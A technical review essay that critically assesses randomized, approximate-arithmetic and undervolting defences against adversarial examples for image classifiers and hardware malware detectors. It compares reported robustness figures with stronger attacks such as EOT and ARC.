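| Noise, no retraining | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise, retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues score robustness by the last column. When the designer adds noise, that score rises from 82.2% to 85.7%, but retraining removes the gain. Noise also lowers the share of all inputs that survive the attack, shown in the column before it, from 69.1% to 60.9%, and retraining reverses that drop.

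Both scores are correct. The noise reduces the share of inputs that the attack turns into errors from 15% to 10%, but the noise itself causes errors on 13%. Most of the apparent robustness comes from class +1, which the shift has moved away from the boundary. In that class, 92.9% of correctly classified inputs stay correct under the attack, compared with 72.4% in class −1. Leaving the noise out gives more correct labels under this attack.

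The model does not cover gradient hiding, because the attacker's best move is the same for every value of r and there is therefore no gradient for the noise to hide.

### How far the theorem reaches

Gao and colleagues prove a theorem based on the example. They measure invariance as the probability that the defended and undefended classifiers give the same prediction. Invariance and clean accuracy strictly rise, while robust accuracy strictly falls, as the boundary moves towards its retrained position. The same happens when the defender adds majority voting.

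The proof assumes one-dimensional inputs, added noise with mean 1 and variance 1, and a perturbation budget of 1. With that budget, exactly half of all inputs are still classified correctly after the attack, wherever the boundary lies and with or without noise. Robust accuracy is measured only on inputs that were classified correctly before the attack, so it equals 50% divided by clean accuracy and falls when clean accuracy rises. It is 59.4% for the undefended classifier, 70.4% with noise, 65.8% after retraining and 59.4% with voting. The trade-off in the theorem therefore comes entirely from leaving out the inputs that the classifier got wrong before the attack.

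When the attacker is allowed larger changes to the input, adding noise can save more inputs than it loses. At ε = 1.5, the share of inputs that survive the attack rises from 30.9% without a defence to 36.2% with noise and retraining, though both are below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

The experiments are stronger evidence for the trade-off than the theorem is. On Imagenette, Gao and colleagues put up to six BaRT transformations in front of a network with 96.9% accuracy: added noise, two kinds of blur, swirling, coarser brightness levels and the deletion of random frequencies. They attacked it with 200 steps of a self-adjusting PGD at a budget of 8/255, without EOT, and took the majority vote of 500 predictions. Retraining the network on transformed images brought its accuracy back above 90%. The same attack had been much less effective before retraining, but afterwards it succeeded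 nearly every time. Stopping the retraining early would not have helped, because much of the protection was lost before most of the accuracy returned.

They also tested adding Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10. The attack aimed for one particular wrong label and averaged 20 draws at each of 100 steps.

| Standard deviation of noise | Clean accuracy before retraining | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate before | Attack success rate after |
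|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% | 83.6% | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 77.9% | 1.1% | 29.5% |
| 0.50 | 12.3% | 71.1% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 12.3% |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy. The networks with no successful attacks were hardly responding to the image, so it is unsurprising that attacks on them failed. Retraining weakened the protection, but attacks still succeeded less often as the noise grew. The strongest noise greatly reduced accuracy.

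Gao and colleagues did not test the full set of 25 transformations, because training with all of them would have taken too much computation, and their theory covers only changes to the input. They expect the trade-off to extend to randomness inside the network. Applying it to noisy chips is an extrapolation, since the noise enters at the weights and sums of every layer. Chip designers face a similar pressure, though, because a chip is more useful if its noise doesn't affect the output of the network running on it.

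### Newer designs

Guesmi and Shafique attribute the failure of earlier defences to gradients that are too similar from one random draw to the next. Their defence, DRIFT, places four small trainable filters in front of a fixed network. They measure the agreement between two filters as the squared cosine of the angle between their loss gradients, which is 1 if the gradients lie along the same line and 0 if they are at right angles. Training reduces this agreement while keeping the predicted labels correct on clean images.

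Their attack did average over the randomness. At a budget of 4/255, 40 steps of PGD with EOT reduced the accuracy of four ImageNet networks from 80–85% on clean images to 48–57%. Adding BPDA made the attack weaker, as expected, because the filters already have exact gradients.

These results need a stronger test. The theorem in *DRIFT* limits how well a change built on one filter carries over to the others, but an attacker can build the change on all of them. Sitawarin and colleagues found that attacks on random transformations work best when the gradients from different draws agree, and DRIFT's training pushes these gradients apart. Without the training terms that do this, robust accuracy under the adaptive attack was below 10%. The large gain from adding them could come from real robustness or from gradients that ordinary EOT handles badly. Guesmi and Shafique checked that the gradients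 neither vanish nor explode, but this does not show which explanation is right.

Other recent designs combine several versions of an image. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) classifies the original and several randomly transformed copies, each passed through at least one smoothing or frequency filter. It treats agreement between the results as a sign that the prediction is reliable. However, an attacker using EOT looks for changes that work on most copies, and such a change could give them the same wrong label.

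*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that shifts the image by up to d pixels in each direction, computes the network's internal features for every shifted copy, realigns those features and averages them. With d = 3 there are 49 copies. The name comes from a signal-processing technique that adds disturbances to recover detail lost in rounding. The method allows random shifts, but the experiments use every shift in the range, so the tested defence is deterministic.

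An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 46.4% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The averaging raised this to 55.2% against an attacker who ignored the defence, and to 52.4% against one who computed gradients through every shift. The second attacker had no randomness to average over and could use the exact gradient, so the remaining gain of six percentage points is more credible than a similar gain against a rough EOT attack. Lao and colleagues report an AutoAttack result, 49.8%, only for the attacker who ignores the defence.

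If the effects of an adversarial change were uncorrelated across the shifts, averaging 49 copies would make the combined effect seven times smaller. Lao and colleagues measured average correlations between 0.09 and 0.41 in the layers of a vision transformer under an informed attack. At a correlation of 0.4, the average of 49 equally strong effects still has 64% of the strength of one, which helps to explain why the gain is modest. Lao and colleagues also count the time and memory the attacker needs as an advantage of the defence. The informed attack took eight times as long on CIFAR-10 and needed 10.6 GB of memory for one ImageNet-sized image, though a single graphics card can provide that much.

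Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, add noise to an internal layer instead of the input. They first record how attacks change that layer's values, then add random noise that varies most in the same directions. Finally, they freeze the network up to that layer and retrain the rest on clean images with the noise switched on. This is again training for invariance, but the later layers learn to ignore the kinds of change that attacks produce rather than an arbitrary blur or rotation.

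One test used a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothing, and attacked it with a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. At a large budget of 0.16, or about 41 brightness steps, accuracy was 33% with the structured noise and 0% without noise. Noise of the same total strength gave 8% when it was independent between neurons but matched to each one's variability, and 4% when it was equal for all neurons. Noise modelled on the effect of random pixel noise worked about as well as the structured noise, so the designer need not know the attack in advance.

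Preble and colleagues do not describe an attack that averages gradients over the noise, so the 33% may be partly due to gradient hiding. The direction of the noise clearly matters against the attacks they ran, but ordinary adversarial training did better, keeping 74% accuracy against PGD at a budget of 0.1, compared with 57% for the structured noise.

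## Fresh noise, fixed chip variation and deterministic approximation

The attacks on random input transformations worked because the attacker could make as many random draws as they liked on their own computer. A chip may be harder to imitate, and how much harder depends on where its irregularities come from.

Fresh noise, such as electrical noise in a measurement, changes on every run. The classifier is f(x; r), where r is the noise drawn for that run, so an attacker can know the noise distribution exactly and still not know the next draw.

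Fixed chip variation comes from manufacturing or programming a chip and doesn't change afterwards. The classifier is f(x; c), where c represents the irregularities of a particular chip. An attacker who has never measured that chip doesn't know c, but can learn it from a single measurement campaign and keep using it.

Deterministic approximation involves no randomness. A designer simplifies the arithmetic, so the chip computes a slightly different function from the intended one, and every chip of that design makes the same errors. The attacker lacks only a model of the arithmetic, which anyone with the design can build.

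Two simple comparisons tell the three apart:

| Kind | Outputs from two runs on one chip | Outputs from two chips of one design | What the attacker lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise | Different | Different | The next draw |
| Fixed chip variation | Identical | Different | This chip's irregularities |
| Deterministic approximation | Identical | Identical | A model of the arithmetic |

Lammie and colleagues call fresh noise "recurrent" and fixed variation "non-recurrent". They treat rounding in digital hardware separately, because an attacker can predict it while preparing an adversarial example. Other researchers call all three "noise", and arguments that hold for one kind are then applied to another.

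### Defensive Approximation

In *Defensive Approximation* (2020), Guesmi, Baklouti and colleagues proposed replacing a chip's exact multipliers with simpler, less accurate ones. A 32-bit floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a string of digits called the mantissa. Errors in the exponent can ruin a network's accuracy, so the researchers simplified only the multiplication of mantissas, which uses 81% of a multiplier's power.

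The circuit works like long multiplication on paper. It multiplies one number by each bit of the other, then adds up the shifted rows with many small circuits called full adders. A full adder takes two bits, A and B, and a carry C from a neighbouring adder. It returns a sum bit and a carry bit that counts double, which together represent A + B + C.

The adder that Guesmi and colleagues chose, AMA5, does no adding. It passes B through as the sum bit and A as the carry bit, so its output is worth 2A + B. Its error is therefore

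(2A + B) − (A + B + C) = A − C.

The output is correct for the four of the eight possible inputs where A equals C, and off by one for the rest. Across a whole multiplier, these errors combine into an error that varies irregularly with the operands. Guesmi and colleagues call it "difficult to predict or model", but the same operands always give the same error.

In 100 million random multiplications, the approximate multiplier's result was too large in absolute value 96% of the time, and the error tended to grow with the operands. The average relative error was 33%. LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, still classified 97.67% of images correctly with the approximate multiplier, without retraining, compared with 97.93% with the exact one. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the figures were 80% and 81%. The approximate multiplier used 51% less energy and took 71% less time.

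Guesmi and colleagues suggest that the inflated products help to resist attacks. Products are largest where the image matches one of the network's filters, so the multiplier exaggerates strong matches. The team measured confidence as the gap between the probability of the correct class and the highest probability among the other classes. This gap exceeded 0.8 for less than 20% of digits with exact multiplication and for 74.5% with approximate multiplication.

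A larger gap between class probabilities does not by itself make an image harder to attack. Suppose two classes have logits of 1 and 0, so their softmax probabilities differ by 0.46. Tripling both logits raises the gap to 0.91, but an attacker still needs the same change to the image to swap the classes' order.

The main evidence comes from attacks prepared on a different classifier. Every attack in the table had a 100% success rate against the exact network.

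| Attack | Prepared on the exact network, digits | Prepared on the exact network, CIFAR-10 | Prepared on a surrogate, digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 12% | 38% | 22% |
| PGD | 28% | 31% | 0% |
| DeepFool | 17% | 35% | 25% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1% | 17% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 2% | 12% | 0% |

In the first two columns, the attacker knows the weights but assumes the chip multiplies exactly. Carlini-Wagner and HopSkipJump are the least successful attacks in these columns. Both search for the smallest change that fools the network, so their images tend to lie close to the exact network's class boundary.

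In the last column, the attacker trains a surrogate on the approximate classifier's outputs. HopSkipJump needs no surrogate because it uses only labels. An attacker could run it directly on the approximate chip, which gives the same image the same label every time, and keep only the images that the chip mislabels. The open question would then be how much those images had to be changed.

Guesmi and colleagues tested an attacker with full access to the approximate classifier, but they had to emulate the multiplier in software, and each adversarial example took five to six days to generate. They therefore ran only Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, on a limited number of digits. On average, the change needed to fool the approximate network was larger than for the exact one by an L2 distance of 1.23 with Carlini-Wagner and 5.12 with DeepFool. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a digit, these differences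 are about 0.04 and 0.18 per pixel.

Those two averages are the best evidence for the defence, but they may overstate its strength. Both attacks follow gradients, and a multiplier whose error jumps irregularly produces poor gradients. An attacker could instead use backward-pass approximation, running the approximate multiplier on the forward pass and multiplying exactly by the same weights on the backward pass. An attacker who owned the chip would also avoid waiting days for the emulation.

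The comparison with quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits, shows how the word "noise" can mislead. On CIFAR-10, between 60% and 74% of adversarial examples prepared on the exact network also fooled a 4-bit version, compared with 17% to 38% for the approximate multiplier. Both methods are deterministic and both produce errors that depend on the input, yet Guesmi and colleagues contrast the input-dependent errors of their design with the determinism of quantisation, which they say lets an attacker reverse engineer the network. *Defending with Errors* (2022) repeats the case for the design and describes it as injecting perturbations throughout the classifier.

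### Other approximate multipliers

Later tests gave mixed results. In *Is Approximation Universally Defensive Against Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks?*, Siddique and Hoque (2021) built versions of LeNet-5 with eight approximate 8-bit multipliers from a public library. They prepared adversarial examples on the exact network, so their attacker also knew nothing about the approximation.

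In a preliminary test, approximate networks withstood PGD better than exact ones, but the result reversed with other multipliers. PGD with a budget of 0.05 reduced the exact network's accuracy by 1 percentage point and one approximate version's by 23 points. An attack that lowers the image's contrast reduced another approximate version's accuracy by 53 points and the exact network's by 0.06 points. On CIFAR-10, approximate and exact versions of AlexNet performed almost the same under gradient-based attacks.

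The contrast result is weak evidence about adversarial examples, since the attack uses no gradient and barely affected the exact network. It suggests that some approximate multipliers make a network fragile when its inputs are unusual. Siddique and Hoque also found that multipliers with larger average errors generally gave less robust networks. Guesmi and colleagues had found the opposite when they compared AMA5 with a more accurate design. In one attack, 42% of the examples succeeded against the more accurate design and 9% against AMA5. The pattern of errors evidently matters as well as their size.

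*Approximate Multiplier Induced Error Propagation in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) helps to explain why, though it deals with accuracy on clean images. If a network adds n products with independent errors, each with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the total error has mean nμ and standard deviation σ√n. With n = 1,000, μ = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the total has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 3, so a small consistent bias outweighs a random-looking spread that is ten times larger in each product.

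In simulations with three ResNet networks, bias was the main cause of severe accuracy loss, and the deepest network deteriorated soonest. AMA5 is strongly biased, since it inflates 96% of products. Guesmi and colleagues tested it only on networks of five and eight layers, so the accuracy loss may not stay small in deeper ones.

Slow emulation is no longer much of an obstacle to testing such chips, and attackers can use the same emulation tools as defenders. An 8-bit multiplier has only 65,536 possible pairs of operands, so a lookup table can reproduce it exactly. *Exploring DNN Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks Using Approximate Multipliers* (2024) describes adding adversarial attacks to AdaPT, an emulator for approximate hardware, and running them on networks as large as ResNet-50 in a feasible time.

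### Random precision switching

In *2-in-1 Accelerator*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) combined deterministic approximation with a fresh random choice. For each run, their chip randomly picks a number of bits, usually from 4 to 16, and rounds the network's weights and internal values to that precision. Four bits allow only 16 levels, compared with 65,536 for sixteen bits, so each precision gives a slightly different network. Samavatian and colleagues count up to 12 such settings.

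The idea relies on adversarial examples made for one precision failing at another. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) had reported this effect, but warned that quantisation alone protects poorly and can hide gradients. In *Any-Precision Deep Neural Networks* (2019), the effect depended on how far apart the precisions were. Against examples made at 8 bits, the network was 73.3% accurate at 8 bits, 74.3% at 4 bits and 81.6% at 1 bit, so moving from 8 bits to 4 hardly helped.

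Fu and colleagues trained the network to make the precisions differ more. They used adversarial training with seven PGD steps, but for each update they picked a precision at random, rounded the network to it, and both attacked and trained the rounded network.

The network also keeps separate normalisation statistics for each precision, which Fu and colleagues say widens the gap between precisions. *Double-Win Quant* (2021) describes a closely related scheme that randomises precision in training and inference. The chip itself has multipliers that can work at any precision in the set without wasting much circuitry, and in simulation it was up to 7.58 times as energy-efficient as an earlier variable-precision design.

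The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for one network, with random precision switching and with adversarial training alone. Clean accuracy was about 82% in both cases.

| Attack | Adversarial training alone | With random precision |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 51.2% | 65.2% |
| PGD averaging over all precisions, 20 steps | 51.2% | 60.1% |
| AutoAttack, budget 8/255 | 47.2% | 54.6% |
| Bandits, no access to gradients | 59.8% | 71.8% |

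Fu and colleagues take the weak result of the Bandits attack as evidence that the defence does not hide gradients. However, Bandits estimates gradients by comparing the classifier's answers to slightly different images. If the precision changes between two queries, that change also affects the comparison, so one would also expect a weak result if the defence did hide gradients.

The second row is more informative, because an attacker does not need random sampling against so few settings. Computing one gradient at each of the 12 equally likely precisions and averaging them gives the exact EOT gradient. Fu and colleagues ran a similar attack that averages the outputs of all the precisions before computing the loss. It removed about five of the fourteen points that random switching had seemed to add.

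An attacker who can keep trying does not need to average, because an example that works at only one of 12 precisions has about an 82% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 runs.

### Where exact averaging falls short

The nine points that remained after averaging may not be real robustness. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that when a defence picks at random from a few classifiers, an attack on their exact average can miss adversarial examples.

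Two linear classifiers illustrate the problem. Each computes a score u·x + 0.9, where a positive score is correct, x starts at zero and the attacker can move it by an L2 distance of up to 1. The vectors u₁ and u₂ have length 1 and lie at an angle of 120 degrees. Moving x by −u₁ lowers the first score to −0.1 and raises the second to 1.4, so the attack succeeds on the half of runs that use the first classifier. The average loss gradient points midway between −u₁ and −u₂, and following it for the full distance lowers both scores to 0.4, which fools neither classifier. The average cross-entropy loss is higher at this second point, at 0.51 compared with 0.48, so an attack that maximises average loss would move x there rather than by −u₁.

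Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, goes through the classifiers one at a time. It searches for a change to the input that fools the current classifier and keeps that change only if the expected accuracy of the whole set does not rise. They tested it on a defence that chose randomly between two CIFAR-10 networks. Robust accuracy was 61.1% under the averaging attack but 40.7% under ARC, lower than the 45.7% for a single adversarially trained network under PGD. They also warned that training classifiers to have dissimilar gradients can inflate results under the averaging attack.

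Random precision switching also picks from a few networks that training has pushed apart, so ARC would be a natural test for it. The 60.1% is only an upper limit, since AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 54.6%. EMPIR, an older defence of the same family, took a majority vote among one full-precision network and two low-precision ones. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented it, along with twelve other defences. They had expected gradient descent on the whole ensemble to be enough, provided the gradients passed correctly through the rounding.

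Larger, more visible changes to an image also still work when a network's precision changes. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025) tested adversarial patches, small high-contrast squares that an attacker adds to an image. Patches prepared on one CIFAR-10 network fooled a different network 84% of the time at 32 bits and 75% at 2 bits. Guesmi et al. rate Double-Win Quant as strong against small pixel changes but weak against patches.

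### High-confidence examples against both defences

Samavatian and colleagues re-tested both designs, as rivals to their own, on two ImageNet networks, VGG16 and ResNet50. They tried seven 8-bit approximate multipliers in place of AMA5 to cover a wider range of errors. For random precision switching, they generated adversarial examples at a fixed precision of either 4 or 16 bits and then ran the defence on them.

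They used the Carlini-Wagner attack and EAD, an extension of it that also penalises the sum of the pixel changes, and varied the confidence parameter κ. They measured confidence as how many standard deviations the largest logit was above the average logit.

Most of the approximation methods restored the correct label fairly often at low and medium confidence. At high confidence they corrected fewer than 20% of the adversarial examples, even though the attacker had prepared for one precision without averaging over the others. An image far from the decision boundary keeps its wrong label when the arithmetic shifts slightly, so the attacker does not need to know the shift.

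Samavatian and colleagues then tried both methods as detectors, flagging an image if the protected and unprotected networks disagreed about it. Detection fell below 50% once confidence exceeded 8. For one approximate multiplier on VGG16, the detection rate for a Carlini-Wagner attack was 68% at κ = 10 and 7% at κ = 70. On ResNet50, the same multiplier flagged 19% of clean images but only 15% of adversarial ones, averaged over all the attacks.

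The re-test is limited because its high-confidence images contain larger changes. At κ = 70, the largest pixel change in each image averaged 0.24, far above the common limit of 8/255. The results also provide no direct evidence about AMA5, whose errors are larger and more one-sided than those of many 8-bit designs. They do show that success against examples near the boundary, which make up much of the original evidence for Defensive Approximation, does not extend to stronger examples.

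### Borderline cases

A software random number generator produces its sequence from a starting value called a seed. A good generator is as unpredictable as fresh noise to an attacker who doesn't know the seed, but an attacker who knows the seed and how many numbers the program has used can easily calculate every draw. For that attacker, the defence is a deterministic approximation. If the defence switches precision at random, this attacker would know the next precision and could attack the network at that precision alone. Dbouk and Shanbhag accordingly assume in their analysis that the attacker cannot influence which classifier the defence picks.

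Some errors repeat within a chip but differ between chips. In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, Stutz, Schiele and colleagues (2021) studied memory that corrupts some stored bits of a network's weights when the supply voltage is low. If the same memory cells fail every time, the errors are a fixed variation of that chip, even if their positions look random.

If the noise is fresh on each run, an attacker can keep retrying the same image, and one that works on 10% of runs will probably succeed within 20 attempts. With fixed variation, an image that works on 10% of chips either always works on a given chip or never does, so repeating it doesn't help. The attacker can still try other images, and the chip's consistent outputs make it easier to search for one that works. Someone attacking many chips at once can average gradients over simulated chips, as EOT does over random draws.

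Many real chips combine fresh noise with stable average behaviour. Suppose a designer wants a weight of 0.50, the chip stores 0.53, and each reading varies around that value with a standard deviation of 0.02. An attacker who can average 100 readings learns the fixed error of 0.03 to within about 0.002, but still cannot predict how each new reading will vary. Lammie and colleagues found in simulation that, at equal clean accuracy, PGD succeeded about as often against fresh noise as against fixed noise. The distinction therefore describes what an attacker can learn but does not by itself predict a robustness score.

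### Which argument fits which kind

The argument that an attacker cannot predict the computation applies only to fresh noise. It is strongest when the attacker has one attempt and the noise is large enough to change the outcome. It is weaker when the attacker can average over the noise, which is especially easy with random precision switching because it has so few settings.

Fixed chip variation may help because adversarial examples made for one chip may not carry over to the next. Lammie and colleagues argue that an attack tuned to one analogue chip is of little use against a large number of others. The variation protects a fleet of devices better than it protects any single device that an attacker can buy, borrow or query.

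Deterministic approximation has neither advantage against an attacker who knows the design. With a particular multiplier, the approximate network may still happen to be harder to fool than the exact one, just as an adversarially trained network is, but this has to be shown with strong white-box attacks on the approximate network itself. For Defensive Approximation, the only such evidence is two attacks on a limited number of handwritten digits.

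## Errors from lowering a chip's voltage

A defender can lower the supply voltage of an ordinary chip until some multiplications return wrong results, and run the classifier with those errors. This requires no new multiplier or random number generator, and the chip uses less power. Two groups proposed this for image classifiers in 2021. One proposed it for computer processors, in *Lower Voltage for Higher Security*, and assumed that the errors change from run to run. The other proposed it for reconfigurable chips and assumed that the errors repeat in the same places on each chip.

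### How a slow signal becomes a wrong bit

A digital chip runs on a clock. At each tick, small storage cells called registers send their bits into a block of logic gates. The gates switch one after another, and at the next tick another set of registers stores whatever values have arrived. Lowering the supply voltage makes the gates switch more slowly but doesn't change the clock speed.

Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh (2023), in *SecureVolt*, give the usual approximation for the delay d of a gate:

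d ∝ V / (V − V_t)^α.

Here V is the supply voltage, V_t is the threshold voltage at which a transistor starts to conduct, and α is a fitted constant, typically between 1 and 2. The delay grows quickly as V approaches V_t. With V_t = 0.4 V and α = 1.5, lowering the supply from 1.0 V to 0.9 V increases each gate's delay by about 18%, and lowering it from 1.0 V to 0.8 V increases the delay by about 47%.

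A 2.2 GHz clock ticks every 455 picoseconds. A signal that takes 400 picoseconds to cross its gates at 1.0 V takes about 473 at 0.9 V, so it arrives after the next tick. The register then stores the old value, which is an error unless the old and new values are the same. A signal that takes 300 picoseconds at 1.0 V takes about 355 at 0.9 V and still arrives in time. Errors therefore begin on the slowest routes through the chip, which engineers call critical paths.

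The power consumption is

P = aCV²f + V·I_leak,

where a is the share of the circuit that switches at each tick, C is the capacitance it has to charge, f is the clock frequency and I_leak is the current that leaks through the transistors. The first term, dynamic power, falls with the square of the voltage. Lowering the voltage by 10% saves 19% of it, and lowering the voltage by 20% saves 36%, with no loss of speed.

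### Most of the saving comes before the first error

Manufacturers run chips above the lowest voltage that works, leaving a safety margin, or guardband, for heat, ageing and differences between chips. *SUIT* (Juffinger, Kalinin and colleagues, 2024) estimates that on current processors the margin for ageing is about 12% of the supply voltage and the margin for temperature is another 3.5%. Undervolting uses up the guardband before it causes any errors.

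Salami, Onural and colleagues (2020), in *An Experimental Study of Reduced-Voltage Operation in Modern FPGAs*, measured how far they could lower the voltage of FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure. They ran five image classifiers on three identical boards. On average, they could lower the voltage by 33%, from 850 to 570 millivolts (mV), without losing accuracy. Below that, accuracy fell exponentially, and the boards crashed when the voltage was 37% below normal.

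A defence has to work in the gap between the voltage where errors begin and the voltage where the board crashes, which is only about 34 mV wide. Each chip needs its own calibration because the lowest safe voltage differed by 31 mV between the three boards. A setting that produces a few errors on one board might produce none on another or crash it.

Salami and colleagues found that removing the guardband made the boards 2.6 times as power-efficient, and that lowering the voltage below the guardband added a further 43%. Most of the power saving is therefore available without the errors, although designers of undervolting defences present it as an added benefit of the defence.

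### Which operations fail

Islam and colleagues measured the errors on an Intel i7-5557U, a laptop processor, at 2.2 GHz. They lowered the voltage in steps of 1 mV while repeating the same multiplication until it failed or the computer froze. Multiplications began to fail between 103 and 145 mV below the normal voltage, depending on the numbers multiplied. One pair of numbers sometimes gave the right product and sometimes gave one of three wrong products, each with faulty bits in a different place.

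The sign bit and the eight lowest bits of the product were never wrong, because their signals have short routes. Additions, subtractions, shifts and bitwise logic produced no errors. *Plundervolt* (Murdock, Oswald and colleagues, 2020) had reported the same contrast on other Intel processors.

The contrast is less clear for vector instructions, which process several numbers at once and which neural-network software uses heavily. Juffinger and colleagues cite a wider survey of Intel processors, which counted the combinations of core, clock speed and voltage at which each instruction failed. Integer multiplication failed at the most combinations, 79, but vector OR failed at 47 and vector XOR at 40. Vector addition failed at only one. An undervolted processor may therefore make errors that a model of faulty multiplication leaves out.

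The error rate rises very steeply. In an earlier paper, *Stochastic-HMDs* (2021), the same three researchers counted how many multiplications the i7-5557U performed before one failed:

| Voltage reduction | Multiplications per error |
|---|---|
| 107 mV | 1,000,000,000 |
| 108 mV | 100,000,000 |
| 109 mV | 10,000,000 |
| 112 mV | 1,000,000 |
| 115 mV | 100,000 |

A change of 8 mV multiplies the error rate by 10,000. Islam and colleagues call the errors controllable, which is fair as long as the temperature is steady and the voltage regulator is accurate to a millivolt or two. They recommend adjusting the voltage as the chip's temperature changes.

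The table also shows that lowering the voltage far enough to cause errors saves little extra power. For a chip that normally runs at about 1 V, the square law gives a saving of 19% at a reduction of 102 mV, just before the first errors, and 22% at 115 mV.

### SecureVolt's robustness tests

Islam and colleagues simulated the errors in software instead of running their classifiers on the undervolted processor. They changed the convolution functions in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, so that multiplications returned wrong results at a chosen rate. The 2021 paper helps explain this choice. Lowering the voltage too far crashed the whole system, and even at low error rates the researchers could not tell whether a fault had occurred in memory or in a computation.

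The experiments covered five networks at fault rates from one in a million multiplications to one in a thousand, and each was repeated ten times. The white-box attacks were PGD and Carlini-Wagner, and the black-box attack was HopSkipJump, which uses only the predicted label. The table gives accuracy under the L2 version of each attack at a fault rate of one in 100,000.

| Network and data | Clean, no faults | Clean, with faults | Carlini-Wagner | PGD | HopSkipJump |
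|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | 98.7% | 96.1% | 42.0% | about 93% | 35.3% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 87.5% | 84.8% | 81.1% | about 82% | 79.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 71.0% | 69.8% | 66.0% | about 68% | 38.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 80.7% | 77.7% | 73.6% | about 76% | 73.0% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 71.5% | 70.1% | 68.3% | about 70% | 68.0% |

Without faults, the networks kept at most 10.4% accuracy under Carlini-Wagner and 6.1% under HopSkipJump. On three of the five networks, a few wrong multiplications seem to restore almost all the accuracy lost to every attack, while lowering clean accuracy by one to three percentage points.

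The other two networks did less well than the paper's summary figures suggest. Islam and colleagues quote 82.5% accuracy for LeNet-5 under Carlini-Wagner and a loss of 2.65 points on clean images, but these figures come from different settings. At the fault rate that gives 82.5%, one in 10,000, clean accuracy falls by more than 13 points to 85.3%. No setting works for ResNet-18 against both Carlini-Wagner and HopSkipJump. At one fault in 10,000, its accuracy rises to 66.3% under HopSkipJump but drops to 11.3% under Carlini-Wagner, about the same as with no defence.

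Protection also depends on the fault rate in a way that is hard to explain. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, AlexNet's accuracy was 14.7% at one fault in a million, 81.1% at one in 100,000 and 24.8% at one in 10,000. Its accuracy on clean images fell only from 86.0% to 75.6% over the same range. Islam and colleagues call the middle rate a sweet spot and argue that deeper networks reach it at lower fault rates because they accumulate more errors. LeNet-5 performs roughly 400,000 multiplications in its convolution layers, so one fault in 100,000 means about four errors per image, whereas VGG-16 performs about 15 billion and would have about 150,000 errors. This explains where the sweet spot lies, but not why AlexNet's accuracy under attack drops by 56 points when the fault rate rises to one in 10,000.

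### The attacks did not average

For the white-box attacks, Islam and colleagues ran PGD and Carlini-Wagner on the network with faults switched on. They did not use EOT, which averages gradients over many runs, so each gradient came from one run with one set of faults. They argue that the faults make it very hard to estimate the gradient's direction, even for an attacker who knows the defence, but they did not test how much accuracy would remain if that attacker used EOT.

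The attacker could also prepare examples with the faults switched off. Islam and colleagues tested whether examples prepared on the exact network transfer to the faulty one. For AlexNet at the recommended setting of one fault in 100,000, Carlini-Wagner examples prepared this way left 77.1% accuracy, compared with 81.1% for examples prepared on the faulty network, so the attack worked slightly better when it ignored the defence.

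At one fault in 10,000 the order reversed, with the examples from the exact network leaving 64.3% accuracy and the attack on the faulty network leaving 24.8%. This is odd if the protection comes from noisy gradients, because fewer faults should give the attacker a cleaner gradient and a stronger attack.

The networks were more robust against the white-box attacks than against HopSkipJump, although a white-box attacker knows more. Islam and colleagues call this counter-intuitive and attribute it to the faults disturbing the gradient at every step of a white-box attack, whereas HopSkipJump never uses the network's internal values. Athalye and colleagues list a black-box attack beating a white-box one among the signs of gradient hiding. Part of the difference may instead come from the larger changes HopSkipJump was allowed, since its L2 budget was 3.5, compared with 1.35 for Carlini-Wagner.

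### Undervolted malware detectors

The same researchers applied the idea to a much smaller classifier, a hardware malware detector, which classifies a running program as malicious or harmless based on the kinds of instructions it executes. Their detector was a neural network with a single hidden layer of 50 neurons, and the dataset contained 3,000 malicious and 600 harmless programs.

The attacker has to keep the malware working, so a perturbation budget measured in pixels does not apply here. The attacker can add instructions that do nothing useful, such as adding zero to a register, until the program's profile looks harmless. To find out which instructions to add, the attacker queries the detector with many programs, trains a surrogate model on its outputs, and modifies the malware until the surrogate classifies it as harmless.

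In the fuller evaluation, *Stochastic-HMDs* (2023), Islam and colleagues made 10% of the detector's arithmetic operations faulty. Accuracy on undisguised programs fell by about two percentage points. A neural-network surrogate trained on the attacker's own programs agreed with the original detector 99% of the time but with the faulty one 75.5% of the time. Malware disguised to get past that surrogate evaded the original detector 81.2% of the time and the faulty one 4.2% of the time.

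The reported detection rate of over 94% holds for four of the six attackers tested. The most successful attacker trained a logistic regression, as a simpler surrogate for the detector, on the detector's own training programs, and 9.7% of its malware went undetected.

All six attackers had only black-box access. Much of the protection comes from noise in the labels used to train the surrogate, but an attacker could query the detector several times on each program and keep the majority answer. Since the faults hardly change the detector's overall accuracy, the majority answers would probably be close to the original detector's. Islam and colleagues do not report testing this.

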